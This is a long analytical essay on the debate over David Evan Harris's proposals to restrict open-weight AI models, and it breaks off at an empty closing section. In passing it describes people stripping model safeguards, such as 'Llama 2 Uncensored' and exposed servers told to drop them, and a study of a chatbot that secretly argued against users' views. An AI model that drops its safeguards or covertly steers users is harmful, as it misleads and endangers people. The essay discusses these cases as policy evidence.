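# Open-source advocates' criticism of David Evan Harris and his replies

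## What Harris argued and who answered him

David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 and early 2024 that companies should not be free to publish their most powerful artificial intelligence models for anyone to download. He had earlier worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook, which was by then the best-known company releasing powerful models this way. He made his fullest case in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI: No Exemptions*, which the online journal Tech Policy Press published on December 4, 2023, after he had spent some months meeting the officials in Washington and Brussels who were drafting AI rules.

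Developers, researchers and policy commentators who favor open release dispute most of this. They argue that Harris overstates the danger and that rules like his would harm research and let a few large companies dominate the market. Most criticize his position without naming him.

### Open-weight and closed models

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The maker of an open-weight model posts the weights online for anyone to download, run and change.

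Many people call the second sort "open-source". Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, prefers "open-weight" because companies typically publish the weights but not the training data or code.

Makers of both sorts usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and may add filters to catch what the training misses. These measures are called safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model, and developers like open weights largely because a small firm can fine-tune a general model for its own work without asking permission.

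OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the weights of its first language model. Harris writes that its leaders decided in 2019 that continuing to publish weights was too dangerous. But according to Björkegren, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, eventually publishing the full version, and closed the weights from GPT-3 onward; some observers noticed that the secrecy began at about the time the models became worth money.

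On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights to researchers who applied and were approved. The weights first became public by accident, when they leaked on March 3.

### From the leak to "unsecured AI"

Harris wrote about the leak in *The Guardian* that June. According to a summary by CITRIS, the University of California research institute with which he is affiliated, he warned that anyone with enough hardware could now run LLaMA without a safety system, and could use it to make false stories more convincing or to write scripts for fake videos of political candidates. When people try to abuse AI, he wrote, "the risks of misalignment increase exponentially". Misalignment usually means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Harris described a simpler problem, in which a system does what a propagandist wants it to do.

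Meta had tried to take down the leaked copies, but on July 18 it released the successor, Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download. From then on Harris was arguing against a company policy, so his December article is much longer and deals more with legislation. "No exemptions" in its title refers to the European Union's AI Act, which was then in its final negotiations. Companies and advocacy groups hoped to have open models partly exempted from the act.

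Harris also explains the word "unsecured" in the December article. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that autumn, had used the phrase "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights", which Harris thought accurate but too cumbersome to say. He did not want "open source" either, partly because the term refers to licenses, which a criminal gang would ignore. He meant "unsecured" to convey both that the maker has chosen not to lock up the weights and that the result threatens security. Anyone who adopts the word partly concedes that weights should be locked up, which is the point in dispute, and his critics do not use it.

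Harris gives nine reasons why a bad actor would nearly always choose an open-weight model over a closed one. Most of them depend on what the maker of a closed model can still do after release.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see the requests it receives, so it can notice abuse, close accounts and cap how much any one user produces. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is limited only by their hardware. Harris connects this with propaganda in particular, because a model can produce personal, interactive messages in unlimited numbers. He adds that a model could also search public records or a stolen database for the people most likely to fall for a scam, a use that gets less attention.

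The maker of a closed model can also keep its safeguards mostly in place, because it can fix jailbreaks, the tricks users find for getting round them, as they come to light. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards altogether. Meta shipped Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and other people soon published "Llama 2 Uncensored". One of Harris's undergraduates installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and asked it about bombs and mass killing. The answers were "compelling, if not fully coherent". This is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weaker evidence of danger, because an incoherent answer about bombs may not help anyone build one. For the claim that models could help design dangerous substances, Harris relies on testers who found significant risks in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both are closed, so his argument is that open models will have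 similar abilities and no working safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at the abuse itself. Harris's example is GPT-4chan, whose creator took a model released by the nonprofit EleutherAI and trained it to write hate speech in the style of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, eventually took it down. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

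Harris's case is strongest on recall. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw it, whereas the maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot retrieve the old one. Harris calls the decision to release an open-weight model "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". A reader who doubts all his examples can still find this argument persuasive, because it does not depend on how dangerous present models are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agrees that nobody can roll back all the existing copies or make sure that they receive safety updates.

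One of the nine reasons is that releasing a model's weights can make closed models easier to jailbreak. Researchers have used open weights to develop jailbreaks, some of which also work on closed models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has since made much the same point.

Individuals with little skill can already make sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented, and Harris treats this as the clearest present harm. For larger harms he looks to "sophisticated threat actors", by which he means militaries, intelligence agencies, crime syndicates, terrorist groups and others with staff, some technical talent and hardware. He anticipated the objection that such groups will build their own models. He answers that a handful of states could, but that training a highly capable model could cost tens or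 hundreds of millions of dollars, and the hundreds or thousands of other groups cannot build anything close to the models companies were giving away. He compares this to nuclear nonproliferation, where the existence of some weapons is no reason to let everyone have them.

His evidence about elections is weaker. He cites a fake audio recording that may have influenced a close vote in Slovakia, but he doesn't say what system produced it, so the example is about deepfakes in general rather than open-weight models. His larger argument also has a gap, because the claim that criminals would prefer an open-weight model doesn't establish how much more harm they would do with it than with a closed model, a search engine or a library. Specialists call this extra harm the marginal risk, and much of the later criticism is about it.

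On January 12, 2024, Harris published a shorter version of the argument in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineers' association, under the title "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous". Critics and commentators tend to cite this version.

### What he asked for

The December article contains 21 recommendations. Harris says he set out to find rules for open-weight models and concluded that they needed almost none of their own: nearly everything he could think of made sense for closed models as well, and makers of closed models would merely find it easier to comply. The main demands on those who make and distribute models were these:

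- A pause on new open-weight releases. It would last until developers had met the other requirements, and until removing a model's safeguards was no longer much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch.
- Registration of every model above certain thresholds, including models already released. A regulator could block a model that failed its tests before release, and could revoke the license of a developer that repeatedly broke the rules.
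- Legal liability for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which for Harris covers every risk in the article. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, would carry some of it.
- Risk assessments and independent audits, with outside testers trying to make the model misbehave.
- Watermarks or other marks of origin in whatever a model generates. Systems without them would shut down after a deadline some months off, and hosting sites would remove the open-weight ones.

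The pause is a clear exception to his claim of even-handedness, since it applies only to open-weight models. Its condition is also very hard to meet, because cheap fine-tuning makes safeguards easy to strip. A pause that began on Harris's terms in December 2023 might well still be in force, since nearly three years later *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how effective safeguards for such models will ultimately be. The watermarking rule would have had a similar effect. Harris writes that he knew of no open-weight developer with a robust watermark that users could not easily disable, so his deadline would probably have removed most open-weight generators of that time from the hosting sites.

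Seven of the 21 recommendations address the places where harm occurs rather than the makers of models. For instance, social networks and phone manufacturers would have to adopt a common label showing where a picture or video came from, and government experts would advise suppliers of custom DNA on how to avoid helping someone make a weapon.

Harris qualified his argument in ways his critics do not always report. He describes himself as a long-time participant in the open-source movement. His students have written some 439,000 words of Wikipedia, and the Global Lives Project, which he founded, has given the Internet Archive close to 500 hours of freely licensed video. He wants tiered regulation because not every open-weight model is a threat. He would let developers release a model if they could show that people cannot repurpose it for harm, though this still leaves the burden of proof on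 developers and requires them to prove a negative. He hopes that open-source AI will flourish once the defenses around it are better.

### Brooks, Thierer and the critics who do not name him

The closest to a direct reply came from Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. *IEEE Spectrum* published his "Open-Source AI Is Good for Us" on February 8, 2024, four weeks after Harris's article in the same magazine. Brooks had a stake in the debate because Harris's December article lists Stability AI among the companies releasing unsecured systems. Brooks's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* presented the company as a developer of open technology that promotes transparency and competition.

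The title and timing of Brooks's piece suggest a reply to Harris, but the passages that became part of the policy record are more general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted them in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Thierer, 2024), a March 20, 2024 filing to an NTIA inquiry into open models. Brooks objected to "premarket licensing and approval requirements" without saying whose. He argued that developers working "from dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with such requirements, and that grassroots innovation might become "collateral damage". Harris's tiers are meant to spare small projects, so the objection applies to his proposal only if the thresholds are low enough to include them.

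Thierer quotes Brooks three times, at one point calling him "one open source developer", though Brooks is a company's head of public policy. He cites Harris in only one footnote, as an example of the fear that people will use open models to build weapons or spread misinformation. Thierer doesn't address any of the nine reasons individually, but three of his general arguments bear on them.

He points out that books, magazines and online videos have long described how to make weapons, and that misinformation goes back to the printing press. This claim about marginal risk is fair when applied to information, but it does not address what Harris says about monitoring or recall.

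Thierer also wants the law to target bad actors and bad outputs rather than the underlying model. He quotes Jeremy Howard, founding researcher of the nonprofit Fast.AI, who wrote of general-purpose models that "we cannot ensure safety of the model itself" and can only try to secure its use. Howard published this in July 2023, so he was not answering the December article. Harris's measures for social networks and DNA suppliers fit this approach quite well. Harris wants further measures because nobody can see who is using a downloaded model. Thierer partly concedes this when he notes that researchers expect real difficulty in constraining uses after release.

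The third argument is about other countries, and here Thierer has the stronger case, at least against a pause that one government imposes alone. On September 6, 2023, less than two months after Llama 2, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open model 2.5 times as large, which no American rule would have stopped. The institute is on Harris's own list of companies that release unsecured systems, and he accepts that without international cooperation there is a significant risk of people circumventing his rules. He had proposed agreements between governments, and eventually a treaty or a new agency, while admitting that none of the talks then under way was close to a binding agreement. He wrote this before either critic published, in anticipation of the objection.

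Brooks was the contact for Stability AI's own submission to the inquiry and later became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025), he extended the argument to the most capable models, warning that keeping them behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

Other writers cite Harris mainly to represent one side of the debate. Communications of the ACM's *Can Artificial Intelligence be Open Sourced?* uses the title of his *IEEE Spectrum* article this way without naming him. In a paper about bond yields, Björkegren cites Harris on the dangers of open models and Brooks on the benefits, without taking a side. Much larger participants have meanwhile joined the general debate. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* reports that in July 2026, 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open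 letter warning Washington not to over-restrict open-source software, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted the letter, claiming that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

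## Do open weights add risk?

Much of the criticism of Harris's position is about marginal risk, the extra harm that open weights make possible. Someone who writes scam messages with a downloaded model might have written the same messages with ChatGPT, or without any AI. If so, restricting open weights would prevent very little harm.

Thierer stresses that weapons manuals and misinformation are older than AI, but he allows that open models "could exacerbate those risks" and thinks they may also help to address them. Neither he nor Harris estimates how much risk open weights might add. Later in the same filing, Thierer cites a paper that 25 researchers had published three weeks earlier, which offers a way to assess this.

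### A test for added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess marginal risk. Most of the authors are academics, but they include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which Harris lists as releasing unsecured systems. They adapted a procedure that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

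1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. A lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how common and how damaging the misuse already is without open models.
3. **Existing defenses.** Describe what already limits the damage, such as spam filters, laws or the removal of illegal images.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add to all this. If the comparison is with a closed model, check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
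5. **Ease of defense.** Consider how defenders could adapt, possibly using open models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and judged six incomplete. Harris's article was not among the seven. A study of disinformation, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts, which is probably much larger. A study of biological weapons made no comparison with what is already on the internet. Only a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step.

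Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was not enough to show how much risk open models add for most kinds of misuse, which is different from finding that they add little. They also point out that an incomplete study may still be right. Bommasani and others at Stanford later discussed the question in the journal *Science*, as Tech Brew (2024) reported.

While the evidence is missing, the right government policy depends on who has the burden of proof. Harris would hold back a powerful model until its developer had shown it was safe. Kapoor and colleagues, in a passage that Thierer quotes, want governments to have sufficient justification before they impose costly rules on open developers. The six steps cannot resolve this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it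 doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of.

Harris's example of the student who questioned "Llama 2 Uncensored" on a laptop does poorly on this test. It makes the misuse clear but leaves unclear who would carry it out, because a student with a laptop resembles a lone amateur, while Harris's gravest warnings concern organized groups with their own expertise. He doesn't say how often people attempt such attacks now, how often they fail for lack of instructions, or what already stops them. The defense he proposes for suppliers of custom DNA would not help against a bomb.

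Harris makes only part of the comparison needed to assess marginal risk. He invites readers to try similar requests on ChatGPT, Bard or Claude and expect a polite refusal, so the open model answers requests that closed ones usually refuse. But he doesn't compare its answers with what a web search would find, and he doesn't report checking whether they were correct. His evidence is also limited to one student, one model and two quoted questions.

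The example shows only that the model answers. Testing whether the answers help would require giving one group the model and another group only a search engine, then grading both on the same task.

### Bans, training costs and recall

Harris's December article predates these critics, but he foresaw the general charge, and three of his arguments bear on it.

Harris argues that a closed lab can ban abusive users and fix flaws. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues agree that makers of open models can do neither reliably, but doubt that closed labs always do much better. Safeguards on closed models fail too, and some abuse looks like honest work. When a customer asks a model to find flaws in software, the company can't easily tell whether the customer wants to repair them or exploit them. Harris's point is much stronger where the abuse is obvious. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release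 openly?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Microsoft quickly fixed a closed image generator after people used it to make nude pictures of Taylor Swift. They accept that nobody can make such a fix for an open model.

Harris also argues that most threat actors could not afford to train such models themselves. This was true of the leading closed models, such as GPT-4, which reportedly cost over $100 million. But Kapoor and colleagues estimate that computing for the whole series of Llama 2 models, Harris's main example, cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Even that amount, which leaves out salaries and failed attempts, would stop a small gang, though probably not a government or a rich criminal syndicate.

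Harris's remaining argument is about recall, a lab's power to revoke access to its models. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July 2026 open letter, disputed the importance of recall in Tech Policy Press the same month. He doesn't name Harris, but he was answering the same argument from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had told Congress three years earlier that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian says that the power to revoke access comes from a lab's contract with its customers, so it binds only them, and "the people in Amodei's threat model were never customers". He adds that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, and that many of the labs releasing the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach.

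The claim about customers is too strong. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study of open models exposed on the internet, makers of closed models have reported that criminal organizations and state-backed groups use their services for phishing, spam and disinformation. The companies can cut those users off, but Krikorian argues more convincingly that the users can then turn to an open model.

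Events in June 2026 gave some support to both men. On June 12 the US Commerce Department shut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about hacking. Both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, which no government could have achieved with models that people had already downloaded. But the next day the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.2, which performs within one percentage point of leading American models, according to *Model Panic*, a 2026 article from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works.

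Recall therefore matters most for a model with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has yet. Krikorian's reply doesn't address that case, because the release itself would put the new ability beyond anyone's control. If a model only matches those already in circulation, being unable to withdraw it matters much less. Harris's pause would have covered both kinds. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints even after a release.

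### Sexual images

Harris's critics come closest to agreeing with him about sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models add considerable risk and that defending against it is hard. By 2020, a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women, but open image generators let people with no expertise make them.

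Thiel and colleagues found in 2023 that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on forums for sharing child sexual abuse images. Most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open image generators pose a significant risk compared with closed ones, but they oppose restricting release. They argue that such models are so cheap to train and run that there are too many potential abusers to police, and that governments would do better to crack down on the sites that distribute the images. Many of the models already run on an iPhone, and a pause on new releases would leave them in use. The evidence therefore supports Harris's view of the harm but not his case for a pause. However, it dates from 2023 and 2024 and can't show how common the images are now.

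### Influence campaigns

AI models have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the political ones, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them. AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Much of the advantage came from writing more, as AI averaged 294 words a reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

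The models used for political persuasion were closed versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, so the experiments did not compare them with open models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found that seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. A propagandist can therefore get a persuasive model by opening an account, at least until the company notices. Under the six steps, this counts as existing risk.

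The effect may also be much smaller outside such experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single openly persuasive conversation. Chatbots can't force anyone into a conversation like that, so the authors think earlier experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy. They didn't compare open with closed models either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI persuasion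 was having such effects in the real world.

An earlier experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 open and closed models on 76,977 people. Adding a component that selected persuasive replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, which equaled or beat the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. This fits Harris's warning that people can adapt open models for abuse. However, the added component was itself a version of GPT-4o, a closed model, so the gain did not come from open weights alone. Tailoring arguments to the individual, another of Harris's fears, added less than half a point on average.

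Overall, this evidence favors the critics. Closed models already persuade very well, and propagandists seem to struggle mainly with finding people who will listen. But Harris worried mostly about fake accounts approaching strangers on social media, which none of these experiments tested.

### Fraud and other crime

For *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet, spent 293 days looking for computers that ran open models and that anyone could reach online. They found 175,108 in 130 countries, all using Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Nearly half offered models that could do more than write text, such as run code or connect to other software.

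At least 201 of the machines, or roughly one in 900, carried standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not read the instructions on most machines. They could read them for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm, Reuters reporter AJ Vicens writes in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

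Harris pictured criminals running models on their own hardware. They could also use a stranger's exposed machine and leave the owner to pay for the electricity, a danger that SentinelLABS points to and Harris did not list. No AI company would see the requests or be able to close an account.

The study supports what Harris says about monitoring and about how abuse could happen. It is weaker evidence that open weights lead to more crime, because the researchers counted exposed machines rather than offenses and did not compare them with closed services.

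### Hacking

Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long had other tools for this, and the authors knew of no evidence that any attacker had succeeded with open models. ChatGPT and Llama 2 could both spot a flaw in the same piece of code. But the authors assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

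OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* supported the same conclusion in August 2025. To see what a malicious user might achieve, the company trained gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and dangerous biology. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and gave only a small number of organizations access to it. The R Street Institute reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software with combinations of older open models. The institute concludes that restricting one model does not contain its capabilities.

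That is a fair argument against relying on closed access, but it also supports Harris's case. If the older models were comparable, anyone could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to offer widely. But the institute gives no figures for the comparison, and it is presumably easier to find flaws in a program after someone has announced that it contains them.

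The institute also reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic argued in September that a later model in the series, GLM-5.3, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

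In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026) described "Black October", a month with a run of critical software flaws, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Counts of disclosed flaws don't distinguish those found by open models from those found by closed ones, and defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. Even so, the evidence on hacking supports Harris more than it did in 2024. His critics can still argue that open models help defenders at least as much as attackers, but these reports don't establish which side gains more.

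### Biological weapons

Direct tests of whether open weights add risk favor the critics. Researchers at MIT had claimed that AI could make biological attacks easier, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the information the researchers obtained from open models was already on Wikipedia and elsewhere online. The research organization RAND then ran a simulated exercise with the kind of comparison that Harris's laptop example lacks. People with access to AI models did no better at developing a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite a second study from 2024 with a similar result.

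Those studies tested early models. In 2025, OpenAI tested a newer model, a specially trained version of gpt-oss that could also browse the web. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and o3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the result offers little reassurance about open models released since.

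Leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists using AI as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). That judgment is about AI in general and doesn't show that open weights add to the danger. But if an open model did give an amateur substantial help, Harris's point about recall would fully apply. Researchers would need to repeat RAND's comparison for each much stronger open model, preferably before its release.

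## Would his rules favor large labs and harm research?

Even if Harris is right that open weights add real risk, rules against them could do more harm than good if they left a few companies in control of AI or prevented outsiders from examining it. Critics of licensing predict both. They say that a large lab can afford licenses, audits and lawsuits that would ruin a small developer, and that researchers cannot properly study a model without its weights. These criticisms are mostly about regulation in general, so they may not apply to Harris's own proposals.

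### The price of a license

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made an early and unusually detailed version of the argument about power. He was answering a white paper on "frontier AI regulation", many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google. In his view, nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, any more than a computer or a pen. If a regulator insists on a guarantee of safety, developers can only keep the model on their own servers and offer the public a narrow service. The few licensed companies, he argues, would still have the unrestricted model and could use it to build better ones and pull further ahead. Newcomers would need a licensing board's permission to catch up, and established firms would have a strong incentive to try to capture that board.

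Howard thinks that if AI progress levels off, such rules would at worst be unnecessary and cause some regulatory capture, which "we can live with". He is mainly afraid of what happens if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Harris's worry about irreversible releases is also strongest in that case, so the two men disagree about which mistake would be worse.

Brooks worries more about small developers. His remark about dorm rooms and dining tables concerned licensing, but in his Senate statement he also urged caution about mandatory disclosure, notification and audits, because independent researchers lack a company's resources and expertise. He opposed new liability rules too, preferring ordinary product liability.

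Brooks's later essay on "digital feudalism", *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), adds a problem that money cannot fix. The maker of a closed model can comply with licensing and liability rules because it controls who uses the model, but the maker of an open model has given up that control and might have to answer for what strangers do. Exemptions for cheap or small models only postpone the problem. Brooks describes a "regulatory cliff", beyond which an open developer faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply.

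Critics often conflate two complaints. A rule that is expensive to follow favors large companies over small ones, while a rule that requires control over users favors closed models over open ones, whatever the size of the company. Meta could easily pay for the audits Harris wants, but it could not monitor or recall downloaded copies of Llama 2. A startup with a closed model might struggle to pay for an audit but could monitor its users from the first day.

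### Where Harris's thresholds fall

Whether the rules would reach anybody's dining table depends on the thresholds. Harris suggests five tests, and a model that meets any one of them counts as higher-risk, whether it is open or closed:

- Its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
- Its training cost more than $100,000.
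- It has more than 10 billion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights.
- It outperforms current models on a standard test of ability or risk.
- It can produce highly realistic images, audio or video.

Harris took the first test from President Biden's executive order, and it sets a very high bar. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. About two of the six go into the model's prediction, and about four into working out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the version with 13 billion parameters took about

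6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 operations.

That is about 640 times below the threshold. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, is about 120 times below it. But Llama 2 13B would still count as higher-risk, because it has more than 10 billion parameters and meeting one test is enough.

The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, would probably still exceed Harris's cost limit. If cost rises in proportion to size, it accounts for at least $300,000 of the roughly $6 million that Kapoor and colleagues estimated for the whole series. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) puts the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter language model at nearly $5 million, almost 50 times the limit.

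Stability AI's image models had between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to be exempt under the size test, but they are still covered by the test for realistic media. Their small size is a poor argument for an exemption, because the evidence that open weights add harm is strongest for sexual images.

Harris's proposal is harder to defend when applied to people who fine-tune existing models. Somebody who spends a weekend adapting Llama 2 13B to answer questions about tenancy law adds very little to the model's cost, but the result still has 13 billion parameters. Harris sets no separate threshold for adapted models, and he would forbid anyone to distribute an unregistered model above his threshold. Stability AI counted 4,560 outside developers who had released 12,132 variants of Llama on Hugging Face by February 2024. Some of those variants are small, but on a plain reading of his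 article, many of these developers would have needed to register their models and submit to an independent audit.

So the objection holds against the limits Harris published. He offered them tentatively, for a standards body to adjust, and raising the limits on cost and size would answer part of the objection. Exempting light fine-tuning would answer more of it, but that would be awkward for him because two of his own examples of abuse, "Llama 2 Uncensored" and GPT-4chan, are adaptations of other people's models. Harris doesn't estimate what an audit would cost, and neither does Brooks in his Senate statement or his 2025 essay, so it is unclear whether the burden would be ruinous or minor.

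### Harris's answers on competition

Harris expected people to say that regulation would create monopolies and stifle innovation, and he answered both points in advance in the December article.

Harris mainly answers that open and closed models would face nearly the same rules. Closed developers would find it easier to comply, which is his critics' whole objection, but he treats that advantage as a fact about the technology.

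Atkinson (2025) defends equal rules in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. Until January 2025, he was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that develops open models. He argues that an open developer who cannot comply with a copyright license must find another way to build the model or do without the material, because difficulty is no excuse for breaking the law. His argument is persuasive for laws that already bind everyone, but Harris is proposing new ones. When a legislature is still choosing a rule, one group's inability to comply is a good reason to look at alternatives.

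Harris also wants governments to pay for computing so that groups without investors can build powerful models. He suggests the National AI Research Resource, a US program to share computing with researchers, as a first step. He has closed models in mind, so public money could create more labs but would do little for a hospital that wants to adapt a model and run it on its own machines. Building these models would also take a lot of money. Atkinson cites an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 cost $191 million to train. Harris's pause on open releases could begin at once, while a public lab would presumably take years to produce a competitive model.

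Harris's proposal to limit vertical integration is more promising. A vertically integrated company owns several stages of the business, such as the chips, the data centers and the models. Harris would restrict this where it shuts competitors out of hardware, cloud services or access to models. These limits would address sources of power that open weights do not. But he gives the proposal one sentence, and his plan doesn't require the limits to be in place before licensing begins. A government that adopted the licenses without the competition policy would bring about much of what Howard fears.

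On innovation, Harris argues that places can gain from regulating early. California passed an organic certification law in 1979, which made life harder for its organic farmers until national standards arrived in 1990 and their experience became an advantage. The state now produces more organic food than any other. The comparison doesn't work very well, because a farmer without a certificate could still sell vegetables without the label, while a developer without a license could not distribute the model.

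His other example, seat belts, is a closer comparison because the law requires them in every car. But carmakers knew how to fit seat belts, while Harris knew of no open developer who could yet meet his watermarking rule.

### Whether openness spreads power

The critics' argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that open models reduce concentration. Atkinson argues that they have done little to reduce the dominance of the largest companies. In October 2020 a programmer released Books3, a large collection of books for training language models, hoping it would help small developers compete with companies like OpenAI. Nearly five years later, a handful of rich companies still dominated the field. Atkinson points out that big firms have often used open software against each other, as IBM did when it invested a billion dollars in Linux to challenge Microsoft. Many businesses that build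 products on AI models use closed ones, although they could modify open ones much more deeply.

He also doubts that publishing a model puts it in the hands of the public. He thinks probably fewer than 100,000 people in the world have the skills to use one, or the time and money to acquire those skills. He reached this rough guess by multiplying another source's figure by five, but he is surely right that most people can't do much with a file of weights.

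His evidence about markets is less convincing. It shows that the largest companies grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared, but it can't show how much they would have grown without open models. He also judges the winners by dollars added, though he acknowledges that startups grew faster in percentage terms.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) give a more mixed assessment in *Untangling AI Openness*. They credit models such as Llama and Stable Diffusion with letting startups and researchers build specialized tools without paying to train a model from scratch. Users who run a model on their own hardware also avoid closed labs' per-request fees. But a biomedical startup that fine-tunes a free model still has to rent computers to offer it to many customers, often from companies that develop models themselves. The largest firms also retain their training data and scarce experts. Nobel and colleagues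 think Meta released Llama to strengthen its own position in a concentrated industry.

Neither work is part of the argument with Harris. Atkinson does not cite him in the chapters on oligopoly and democratization. Nobel and colleagues cite the *IEEE Spectrum* article in a footnote about deepfake pornography, and draw on other scholars to explain how incumbents benefit from partial openness.

Their findings are evidence against the view that open weights will break up the market, but they support Harris much less than they might seem to. If a few companies already control the chips, the data and the experts, a rule that also kept new weights under their control would make the concentration worse. Nobel and colleagues themselves want governments to have alternatives to licensing schemes that open models could not satisfy.

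### What researchers need

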